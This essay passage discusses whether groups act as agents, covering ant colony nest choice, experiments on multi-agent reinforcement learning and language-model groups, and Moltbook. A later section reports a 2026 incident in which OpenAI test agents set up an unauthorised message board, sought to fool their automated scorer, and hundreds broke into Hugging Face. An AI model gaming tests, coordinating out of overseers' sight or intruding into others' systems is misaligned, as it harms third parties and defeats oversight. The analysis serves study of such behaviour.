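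The likely explanation is that most scouts in a colony visit only one site, so they can't compare the decoy with other sites. An isolated ant has to visit several sites itself, and comparing them misleads it.

### How colonies decide

Other experiments support this explanation. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, timed how long lone ants and colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus* took to move into a new nest. Having two sites available instead of one should slow down a decision-maker that compares them, but speed up one that assesses each separately and accepts the first to pass. For instance, if each site is equally likely to take 60 or 120 minutes to be accepted, one site takes 90 minutes on average, but the faster of two takes 75.

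When there were two nests, lone ants were slower and colonies were faster. The table also includes results from two related experiments by Sasaki and Pratt's group.

| Test | Lone ants | Whole colonies |
|---|---|---|
| A decoy is added | Preference between the good nests changes | Preference stays the same |
| Two nests instead of one | Slower | Faster |
| Four good and four poor nests instead of one of each | Much less accurate | As accurate as before |
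| Two nests that are hard to tell apart | Less accurate than colonies | More accurate than lone ants |
| Two nests that are very easy to tell apart | About 90% correct | About 80% correct |

The last two rows come from Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, with the percentages reported in National Geographic's *Madness of crowds single ants beat colonies at easy choices*. Colonies do better than single ants on difficult choices but worse on easy ones. They probably do worse on easy choices because ants that happen to find the poor nest early can recruit others to it before the colony has found the better one.

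This kind of recruitment is positive feedback, since every recruit can bring more. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* uses a mathematical model to argue that such feedback can also make a group's preferences inconsistent. The best feedback strength depends on the number of options, so a group tuned for two options may change its preferences when it faces more. Slime moulds, which have no brain, change their preferences between foods when other foods are added. The ants' immunity to decoys may therefore hold only for some sets of options. A single decoy test is also much less demanding than the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which covers many choices at different prices.

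Isolation could also exaggerate the contrast, because taking an ant out of its colony changes much more than the number of decision-makers. Sasaki and colleagues point out that a worker rarely makes such decisions alone, and that natural selection has not shaped workers to succeed by themselves.

It also matters whether the colony as a whole makes the choice. *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* (Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer, 2010) describes a tension between decisions that emerge from many poorly informed ants and individual ants' considerable abilities. If a few scouts that had seen every nest made the decision, the colony's preferences would be theirs, as in a group with a dictator. The decoy results count against this, because the ants that see every option are the ones the decoy misleads.

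The rules each individual follows could be very simple. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each ant either accepts a nest and recruits others to it, or rejects it and keeps searching. The model reproduces colonies' choices even though no ant in it compares two nests. Someone who thinks an agent must represent its options and goals could take this as a reason to deny that the colony is an agent. The colony can still count as an agent by the behavioural standard, as long as its preferences keep predicting its choices when circumstances change.

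Colonies can also adjust those preferences. In another experiment, colonies chose between a dark nest with a large entrance and a bright nest with a small one, both before and after a series of moves in which the available nests differed in only one of the two features. *ASU scientists discover that ants, like humans, can change their priorities*, from ASU News, reports that colonies that had been choosing by light level gave light more weight in the final choice, while colonies that had been choosing by entrance size gave light less weight. An analyst who pooled the choices from before and after the moves would find them inconsistent, although the colony had adapted sensibly. Pratt says it is still an open question how hundreds of ants reach a consensus on the new priorities. Each ant may have learned separately, or the experience may have changed how strongly the ants recruit each other.

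## Controlled experiments on groups of AI agents

Researchers who run their own AI agents can restart a group as often as they like, change one sentence of its instructions, and compare hundreds of otherwise identical groups. They cannot do this with starlings or macaques, so experiments on AI agents should be better at separating coordination from the effects of shared habits and surroundings, although few use this advantage fully.

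### Influence between agents that learn

The early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues gave agents a bonus for influencing each other. If agent 1 takes action $a_1$ in situation $s$, its influence on agent 2's action $a_2$ is

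$$c = \sum_{a_2} p(a_2 \mid a_1,s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a_2 \mid a_1,s)}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid s)\,p(a_2 \mid a',s)}.$$

The denominator is the probability of agent 2's action, averaged over everything agent 1 might have done. Suppose agent 1 moves or stands still equally often, and agent 2 turns left 90% of the time if agent 1 moves but 10% of the time if agent 1 stands still. Agent 2 then turns left half the time overall, so agent 1's influence is 0.53 bits whichever action it takes. The comparison holds the situation fixed, so a signal that both agents can see doesn't count as influence.

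Jaques and colleagues tested a bonus for influencing other agents in two games in which selfish behaviour leaves everyone worse off, and groups with the bonus earned more in total. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movements revealed that an apple was nearby. These results are good evidence that influence can help a group. But the agents influenced each other because the researchers rewarded them for it, so the influence is not a sign of a shared goal.

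*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) found that agents can appear to communicate even when their messages don't affect what other agents do. Pairs of agents played simple games with random payoffs and could send messages before acting. An agent's messages carried information about its own next action, as if it were announcing its plans. But when the researchers scrambled the messages, the agents did about as well as before, so the receivers had been ignoring them. The messages and actions were probably correlated because the same parts of an agent's network produced both. The paper recommends changing a message and checking whether the receiver acts differently.

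### Influence between agents that never met

Learning can also create false evidence of influence. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a social dilemma and a coordination game, then tested 2,000 pairs of agents from separate runs of each game for transfer entropy. The agents in each pair never interacted, so a sound test would falsely detect influence in about 5% of pairs.

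| Method | Social dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with fully shuffled rounds | 100% | 99.95% |
| Compare with series shifted in time | 100% | 98.2% |
| Discard the early part of training, then shuffle | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Take the stage of training into account | 5.05% | 8.55% |
| Shuffle only within blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

The errors arise because the agents start by acting mostly at random and gradually explore less. Two series that both drift will be statistically related even if nothing connects them. Full shuffling removes the drift from the null model but not from the real data, so the real data score higher. Papadopoulos and Psannis got the same result from simulated coin tosses whose bias changed over time.

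Shifting a series in time works for agents that never change, like those in STEADY, but not for agents that drift. Shuffling within blocks compares early rounds only with other early rounds, so both the real and the shuffled data keep the drift. It detected 82.5% of the links that the researchers had added at one strength, compared with 58% for the method that accounts for the stage of training. But in a version of the social dilemma with four learners instead of one, it still reported influence in 9.8% of unconnected pairs. Language-model agents that gradually converge on an answer also drift, so the same problem could affect them.

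### Emergence inside a single network

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) used integrated information decomposition (ΦID) to track emergence during training over 50,400 episodes. The study's parts were 64 units inside one agent's network, so its results don't directly concern groups. They divided the units into two sets, averaged the activity of each set, and measured how much information about the future of the two averages was available only from both together.

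Pigozzi and Levin trained agents on six tasks and scored how closely long-term changes in emergence followed the direction of increasing reward. A score of 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite. The three simplest tasks scored between 0.86 and 1.00, and the next two scored 0.35 and 0.49. The most complex task, a survival game called Crafter, scored −0.95. They suggest that agents may spend longer exploring in that game. From one step to the next, emergence and reward were almost unrelated in every task.

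Emergence in the first 20% of training predicted an agent's final reward better than any one of five standard measures, such as entropy. When Pigozzi and Levin combined the five, emergence predicted reward less well than the combination in four tasks, equally well in one and better in one. Adding emergence to the combination improved predictions in three tasks. Emergence therefore seems to be a useful summary of how training is going, but simpler measures also capture much of the same information. A similar study of teams, with each agent as a part, would also need to compare emergence with simpler measures, both singly and combined.

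### Ten agents and a hidden number

The most detailed test of emergence in a group of language-model agents is an experiment Riedl presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many agents there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

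The game is hard for agents that all guess the same way. Suppose the target is 87 and each of ten agents keeps guessing the middle of the range that still seems possible. They all guess 25, then 12, 6, 9, 7 and 8. If they all guess 8, the total of 80 is too low, and if they all guess 9, the total of 90 is too high. They are then stuck, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. To reach 87, they have to guess different numbers, for example with three agents guessing 8 and the other seven guessing 9.

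In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, Riedl found that each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the model's temperature setting from 0 to 1, which makes its answers more random, increased the odds by about 50%. This fits the example, since randomness helps identical agents make different guesses.

The main experiment had 200 groups in each of three conditions, all with ten GPT-4.1 agents at a temperature of 1:

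- The plain prompt explained the game and told the agents to search by guessing the midpoint.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character with a name, a job and a personality, drawn from a list of 20.
- The theory-of-mind prompt added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess. It suggested that some might be guessing higher or lower and told the agent to complement the group.

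The theory-of-mind prompt therefore includes an instruction to do what the researcher hopes to observe. If the agents take on complementary roles, this shows that they can follow the instruction, but it doesn't show that such roles arise on their own.

### Weak results in single groups and a strong pooled result

Riedl recorded how far each guess was from an equal share of the target and classified each result as high or low. Riedl calculated the practical criterion $\Psi$, using the group's total error as the macro variable, and calculated emergence capacity (synergy about the next guesses) for each pair of agents.

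Only about 3.5% of groups had a significant $\Psi$, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But when Riedl pooled the 600 groups' p-values with Fisher's method, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. Fisher's method sums $-2\ln p$ over all the groups, so many slightly low p-values can produce a tiny combined p-value. For example, if all 600 groups had a p-value of 0.2, none would be significant alone, but the combined p-value would be below 10⁻³⁵.

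The pooled result could come from a weak effect in most groups. A single game would often be too short to reveal such an effect, as about 23% of groups finished before round ten. The result could also come from a null model that is slightly wrong in the same way for every group, because pooling hundreds of groups makes a small shared error look as convincing as a real effect.

Drift in the agents' guesses could cause such an error. The guesses change quickly at first and then settle, and Riedl's null model destroys this pattern by moving blocks of two rounds to different points in the game. Riedl therefore repeated the analysis after subtracting a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses. The median bias-corrected $\Psi$ fell from 0.187 to 0.073 but remained significantly above zero. A midpoint search takes large steps first and small steps later, so subtracting a straight line can't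 remove all of its drift.

Riedl also used a baseline of simulated agents that follow the midpoint search exactly, which had a median of 0.110. These agents have no randomness, whereas GPT-4.1 agents at temperature 1 do. A closer baseline would replay a real group's feedback to ten separate GPT-4.1 agents, so that their guesses could not affect each other.

### Differences between the three prompts

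The three prompts had different effects on different measures. The p-values in the table are for tests of whether the scores are above zero after correction for bias. The three-category analyses sort guesses into low, middle and high.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Psi$, trend removed | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Share of groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
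| Emergence capacity, three categories, trend removed | p = 0.0004 | p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | p = 0.991 |
| Emergence capacity, three categories, simulated search removed | p = 0.999 | p = 0.896 | p = 0.025 |
| Three agents' information about the next error, trend removed | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

If $\Psi$ measured how much a group acts as one, the plain groups would be the clearest case and the theory-of-mind groups the least clear. Riedl concludes the opposite, that only the theory-of-mind groups work as an integrated, goal-directed unit. This mismatch may arise because $\Psi$ penalizes redundancy, and agents that align with each other share more information. But emergence capacity, which has no such penalty, was also least common in the theory-of-mind groups.

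The two rows with three categories give opposite results. Only the plain and persona groups have significant synergy when the trend is removed, while only the theory-of-mind groups do when the simulated search is removed. Riedl prefers the second analysis because it removes whatever independent agents would do in response to the feedback. That is a sensible reason, but the simulated agents are a poor match for the real ones, and a p-value of 0.025 is not strong evidence after so many tests. An analysis of $\Psi$ restricted to the first ten rounds is consistent with Riedl's interpretation, since only the theory-of-mind groups were significant (p = 0.028).

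The clearest effect of the theory-of-mind prompt is in the last row. Riedl calculated $I_3$, the information that three agents together carry about the group's next error, and then subtracted the information carried by the best pair among them:

$$G_3 = I_3 - \max(I_{12},\, I_{13},\, I_{23}).$$

In the theory-of-mind groups, $I_3$ was clearly positive but $G_3$ was about zero, so a third agent added almost no information. Riedl concludes that the agents were aligned in pairs and that their information was largely redundant. This is a natural result because the agents could only respond to the same feedback. The prompt seems to have made the groups more predictable by making their members reveal more similar information about the next error, and synergy doesn't measure that kind of dependence.

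A predictable error also doesn't mean that a group is approaching its target. A group that alternates between 80 and 90 has a perfectly predictable error but never reaches a target of 87. Riedl's correction removes this two-round cycle, because shuffling blocks of two rounds leaves it unchanged, but would not remove a slower cycle.

### Roles, personas and success

Riedl also tested whether agents in the same group behaved in consistently different ways, for example whether some kept guessing higher than others. These differences were more common with personas and most common with the theory-of-mind prompt. Some agents explained their choices in terms of what others might do. One chose 8 to cover the lower numbers in case another agent picked 9 or 10.

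Neither the choice of personas in a group nor their diversity made a detectable difference. Riedl infers that agents need some marker to build a role around, and that almost any persona can serve as one. In 32% of groups, agents changed their guesses at significantly different rates, so learning speed explains part of the differences between agents.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl then tested whether synergy and redundancy were linked to success across all the groups. Successful groups stop early and so have less time to develop synergy, which can make synergy appear to cause failure. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy only in the first ten rounds and gave extra weight to groups that resembled those that had already finished.

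Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their combination did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). One more unit of redundancy multiplies the effect of a unit of synergy on the odds of success by $e^{0.24}$, or about 1.27. Riedl attributes this to redundancy keeping the agents aimed at the same target while synergy lets them make different contributions. This would fit the example, in which all ten agents need to know that the answer lies between 80 and 90, but some have to guess 8 and others 9.

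This result is only a correlation, because Riedl assigned the prompts at random but not the levels of synergy and redundancy. In a further analysis, Riedl estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt raised the probability of success by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy. The p-value was 0.053, which Riedl calls marginal in the main text and significant in the appendix. The estimate also conflicts with the lower share of theory-of-mind groups that had significant emergence capacity.

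Riedl and Rosas later presented the experiment as confirmation of emergence in groups of language models. Riedl is an author of both papers, so this doesn't add independent support. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently.

### The same game with four other models

Riedl ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models. All four date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may behave differently. The last three columns give pooled p-values from Fisher's method, where "< 0.001" means the paper reports 0.000.

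| Model | Success: plain | Success: persona | Success: theory of mind | $\Psi$ | $I_3$ | $G_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 | < 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 | 1.000 | < 0.001 |

The pooled test of emergence capacity was significant for every model, including Llama 3.1 8B, most of whose groups failed. Riedl says the three more capable models all showed strong evidence of emergence on both criteria, but Gemini's pooled $\Psi$ was not significant. A different test did find Gemini's $\Psi$ above zero under two of the three prompts. In groups of all three models, a third agent added information, unlike in GPT-4.1 groups with the theory-of-mind prompt.

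The values of $I_3$ also show that predictability and success do not always occur together. Llama 3.1 8B groups had a highly significant $I_3$ but usually got stuck swinging between too high and too low. Qwen3 groups succeeded more than half the time without a significant $I_3$.

Qwen3 often reasoned in circles. For example, after learning that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, an agent would keep rereading the instructions without realising that the other agents' guesses could have changed. Riedl fixed this by telling Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering it more than once. This instruction gives agents a stronger memory of their own guesses. Agents like those of STEADY can have synergy from memory alone, so the instruction may have contributed to Qwen3's results for emergence capacity, which were the most significant of the four.

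Thinking about a partner doesn't always help agents coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a game in which one agent has to guess an animal or decline to guess, and both agents do well only if they share a convention. The agents did worse when the researchers told each one that its partner was an identical copy of itself, although this should have made the game easy for an agent with a stable idea of the natural convention. Rewording the description of the game also changed their choices arbitrarily.

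### Group size and the direction of bias

A group can also reach an outcome that its members would not have chosen alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with the naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and no one tells the agents to agree as a population.

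Running thousands of language models would be very expensive, so Flint and colleagues obtained each model's probability of choosing each word after every possible history of up to five remembered meetings. With two words, there are 1,365 such histories. They then simulated agents that draw their choices from these stored probabilities, and the results closely matched games between live models. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model.

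The experiments tested 11 pairs of words in populations of 24 copies of the same model. Sometimes the population strengthened a preference its members already had. In other cases, agents with no initial preference almost always settled on the same word, or the population settled on the word its members initially preferred less. For the pair "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" while GPT and Llama populations converged on "his", although all four models started with nearly the same preference.

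An agent's first choice doesn't reveal how it will react to experience. A model with no initial preference might still favour one word after a meeting in which the two agents disagreed, and this small advantage can accumulate over many meetings. A standard version of the naming game, in which agents' biases don't depend on their history, can strengthen a preference but can't create or reverse one.

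Larger populations are more predictable because chance matters less in them. GPT populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" 59.9% of the time with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100, and essentially always with 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay", so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal.

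For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replace the simulation with an equation. If $x_k$ is the share of agents with history $k$, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j),$$

where $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent with history $i$ has history $k$ after meeting an agent with history $j$. The first term counts agents that leave history $k$ and the second counts those that arrive at it. In most cases, either only agreement on the favoured word is stable, or agreement on either word is stable but a population that starts without any history ends up at the favoured one. A few Llama populations never agreed, and the equation explains this too, because agreement on either word was unstable or nearly so.

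These results are strong evidence that tests of single agents can fail to predict what a group will do, but weaker evidence that the group is itself an agent. When a population always settles on "gay", the stored probabilities of its members predict that outcome without assuming that the population prefers the word. Intervention could provide better evidence. If agreement on either word is stable, a population will stay with the other word after an experimenter pushes it to full agreement on that word, but a group that wanted the first word would not.

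The naming game also shows that information measures can miss an important group effect. Once a population agrees, nobody's word changes, so $\Psi$ is zero within that run. If the population is small enough to end on either word, then across runs all the agents carry the same information, as in COPYING, and $\Psi$ is negative.

The study was limited to populations in which all agents were copies of one model and any agent could meet any other. When Flint and colleagues let agents exchange short written reasons as well as words, larger populations still developed stronger biases, but the researchers haven't yet established whether reversals also occur in this setting. They use "collective misalignment" to mean that a population's choice differs from its members' preferences, not that it conflicts with human values.

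### Measuring influence in conversations

In most groups of language-model agents, the members exchange text, which is hard to reduce to a few categories. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use a language model to calculate how much one speaker's messages help to predict another's. Their measure, semantic transfer entropy, is

$$\mathrm{STE}_{Y \to X} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(X \mid X^-,Y^-,Z^-) - \log_2 p(X \mid X^-,Z^-)\big].$$

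Here $X$ is the next message, $X^-$ and $Y^-$ are the two speakers' earlier messages, and $Z^-$ is everything anyone else has said. To calculate the second term, the researchers stop the model from using $Y$'s messages when it predicts $X$. Each word then gets a score the same way each turn did in the school of tetras.

In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, the score averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction. This shows who was steering the conversation, but not whether the listener changed their mind, because a question makes its answer easier to predict even if the person answering is not persuaded. In 133 recorded therapy sessions, the score from therapist to client averaged 1.62 in poor sessions and 0.76 in good ones, where the therapist is meant to follow the client's lead.

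Goodall and colleagues also divide the information that several texts carry about another text into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. In 325 arguments from student essays, pairs of premises carried an average of 0.32 bits per token of synergistic information about the conclusion and 0.63 bits of redundant information. These figures rely on minimum mutual information (MMI), so the synergy figure is an upper limit. Redundancy became more dominant as the number of premises rose from two to four.

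The researchers haven't yet tested these measures on working teams of AI agents, although one experiment used 3,000 dialogues written by GPT-5-nano. The scores also depend on which model makes the predictions. Two speakers who know the same unrecorded fact could seem to influence each other even if they don't.

Experiments on AI agents can avoid part of this problem. When the receiving agent is itself the model making the predictions, hiding a message from it is an intervention on that agent, not just a change in an observer's forecast. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measures a peer's influence in this way, by stopping the receiver from attending to the peer's message. Replacing the message with the peer's internal state, written directly into the receiver's network, reproduced at most about 11% of the message's effect, so most of the influence depended on the words.

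Hiding messages also helps to separate what an agent saw from what affected it. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) formalises this distinction with two maps of a population, one showing which agents have seen each other's messages and the other showing which have influenced each other. An agent with limited attention can receive a hundred messages and respond to only three, so counting logged messages would greatly overstate how connected the group is.

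*Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores based on a model's internal activity. One estimates how much an agent's answer depends on the text it received, and the other how much it depends on knowledge from training. In one test, eight agents with different assigned specialities answered a question, and a ninth reviewed their answers. The reviewer relied more on the agent whose speciality matched the question. In another test, a chain of agents received more and more information about a species, and their reliance on knowledge from training fell only while the information was new.

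The results from a more realistic task are less conclusive. A team of agents that could search the web and read files answered 11 of 52 questions correctly. When Chen and colleagues removed the evidence the team relied on most, it answered three fewer correctly, and removing the evidence it relied on least made no difference. Only six pieces of evidence were decisive, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of the rest (p = 0.066), so Chen and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. They also caution that an agent can rely heavily on a message that is wrong.

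## What has been observed in large populations of AI agents

In 2026, AI agents interacted in much larger groups than those in controlled experiments, in settings that nobody had designed to test whether a group acts as one. Two of these groups left detailed records: agents that OpenAI was testing in July, and the users of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

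In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It intended each agent to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for each other, and many of these then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days investigating at OpenAI's premises for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack.

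These agents had a lot in common before they communicated. About 95% were copies of a single unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, according to its technical report (2026). They also faced the same problem. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by fooling the automated scorer. The agents also mistakenly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. Many of them would therefore have had the same goal even without communicating.

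Agents had used similar boards since May. OpenAI erased the messages on 6 July and restarted its tests the next day, and by 8 July agents in the new runs were leaving messages again. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. This explains the board's return without assuming that a group of agents valued the board and restored it.

### A common aim and separate motives

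Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident, label the reasons for joining the attack that 100 agents gave in their private reasoning. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
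| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Acting for either of the two most common reasons would help an agent with its own task, so a model of separate agents that pool information predicts most of this behaviour, but not all of it. Agents often posted discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no attempts to benefit from the board without contributing. Some even ran experiments that could ruin their own chances and inform only the other agents.

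Those volunteers often had little to lose, because many expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway and others had almost used up their budgets. One agent that still had a large budget agreed to end its run early after others pressed it, reasoning that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". A single agent in control of all 1,200 would also sacrifice the least useful ones first, so cases like this fit a one-agent model and a many-agent model equally well.

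Members with good prospects provide a better test because the two models make different predictions about them. One agent proposed a risky experiment that would inform the whole board, but cancelled its attempt minutes before finishing because of the danger to its own task. This fits the model of separate agents better, although it is only one case. Wijk and colleagues give examples of agents that accepted or resisted such requests, but not acceptance rates, which someone with the transcripts could calculate.

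The two reports also differ on whether the group succeeded. OpenAI writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives", while Wijk and colleagues say that the agents never found a general way past the scorer. Both can be right if OpenAI means breaking into Hugging Face and Wijk and colleagues mean passing the test. The agents seem to have broken in to help them pass the test. One leading coordinator apparently lost interest once other agents found no link between Hugging Face and the test, though its record ends soon afterwards.

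The agents' false belief offers a way to test what they wanted. They had already worked out answers that would have passed, because OpenAI didn't check how an agent got its answer. If an experimenter had told them this, agents that only wanted to pass would have submitted their answers and stopped, while agents that had come to value the group's projects for their own sake would have carried on.

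### Division of labour and dissent

The agents divided up their work. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Agents also developed conventions for owning a task, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan. In one case, an agent whose colleague had gone silent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over the colleague's job. The colleague later returned and thanked the agent.

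Other attempts at coordination failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a plan, and some agents complained that others had overwritten their work. After a case of mistaken identity, 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically. None of this rules out a collective agent, since a company can also have quarrelling directors, but it is a reason not to describe everything that happened as coordinated.

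Open dissent was rare. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another that kept its access but avoided actions that could damage Hugging Face's systems. A third asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it on ethical grounds. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

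About 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined the attack, but few of them can be counted as dissenters. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined quickly, which leaves about 50 that did not. Most of the others that never joined had probably stopped before the attack or arrived after it.

Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one agent's breakthrough. The agent that posted the news clearly influenced the others, but the speed of the change doesn't show that those agents also influenced each other. Hundreds of copies of one model could each have decided separately to participate, since all of them read the same post and were seeking information about the scorer.

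### What the incident's records could support

Neither investigation calculated a measure of emergence or goal-directedness, but the records are unusually detailed. They include about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' private reasoning and cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. An analyst can often see which agent read a message and what it did next. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate, from 1 to 5, how much each important message changed its reader's behaviour. These ratings are the closest thing to a measure of influence in either report, but they rely on the model's guess about what the reader would otherwise have done.

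The practical criterion $\Psi$ would be hard to use. Suppose an analyst sorts the board's activity into three projects, takes the leading project in each hour as the macro variable, and records which project each of the 700 attackers was working on. The board was active for about 120 hours in the period studied, so even if an agent's project carried no information about the next hour's leading project, the estimate of that information would be about 0.024 bits too high. $\Psi$ subtracts all 700 estimates, so it would come out about 17 bits too low, although the macro variable can carry at most 1.6 bits. The error would be larger in practice because most agents were present for only part of that period.

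Repeated runs would help, but the earlier boards are poor substitutes for them because they involved related models with similar training. Researchers also cannot easily rerun the incident with one message removed. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated the main model and barred its own researchers from using it.

The incident did include some accidental interventions. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that GPT-5.6 Sol had classified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. This fall can't be attributed to the loss of the coordinators alone, because many ordinary agents stopped too, whereas biologists who removed policing macaques from a group could attribute the change to those few animals. The agents may also have lost interest in the attack because it had produced little useful information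 about the scorer.

Crashes that reset single agents are more promising. A reset erased an agent's recent memory but left the message board intact, and one agent later noticed messages it didn't remember writing. If agents usually resumed the same assignments after rereading the board, this would suggest that the board preserved the group's plans. Starting something else would suggest that the plans depended more on each agent's own memory.

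The investigators also have no baseline for individual agents, because they analyzed only agents that used the board. They believe the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably would not have, but they acknowledge that this is hard to know without experiments. OpenAI could compare agents that found the board with agents that didn't. It would have to match them by task and by how long they could reason, since it found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join.

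Words such as "swarm" and "collective" add little to these facts. The agents used "collective" themselves, sometimes mistakenly. For example, the agent that started the main board concluded that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently unaware that they were responding to its own message. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their reading and found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They warn that it may have exaggerated how coordinated the agents were.

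### Influence on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents only. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports over 2.8 million registered agents, which also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts about 185,000 active agents, which wrote over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

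The latter study found many of the statistical patterns seen in human online communities, for example in how activity and popularity are distributed. These similarities are weak evidence that the agents formed a society of their own, because language models learn from human writing, and a site that shows popular posts first can concentrate attention on a few posts whether its users are humans or agents.

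*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and looked more directly at how they responded to each other. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their later posts drifted from their declared personas. They adopted the conventions of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a thread were followed by more conflict in the replies, although agents usually withdrew from personal disputes instead of escalating.

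The objections are good evidence that agents reacted to each other, since an objection answers a particular post. The spread of hostility is less clear evidence, because a thread's topic can make many of its posts hostile even if the agents don't influence each other. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites earlier work that found toxic posts concentrated in political and economic discussions. To separate influence from topic, a researcher could give fresh copies of the agents the same thread with and without the hostile post.

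Agents could also drift from their personas for reasons other than social influence. *The Moltbook Files* describes this drift as movement towards the broader behaviour that models learn in training. If every agent slowly reverts to the default behaviour of its underlying model, agents that share a model will become more alike even if they ignore each other. A fair baseline would be the same agents writing for just as long without reading anyone else's posts.

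### Human prompting and missing context

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop, but other sources give reasons to doubt this. An agent can have a human operator, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* acknowledges an ongoing debate about whether people take part. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz about a database leak that exposed millions of authentication keys. Anyone with an agent's key could presumably have posted in its name.

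A public post looks the same whether an agent wrote it on its own initiative, an agent wrote it on its operator's instruction, or a human wrote it under the agent's name. This matters when interpreting descriptions such as "coordinated swarm behavior", the phrase *The Moltbook Files* uses to summarise some earlier findings. Several accounts that post the same thing may be responding to each other, but they could also be copies of one model reacting alike. They could also be controlled by one human operator, who might then be the only agent involved.

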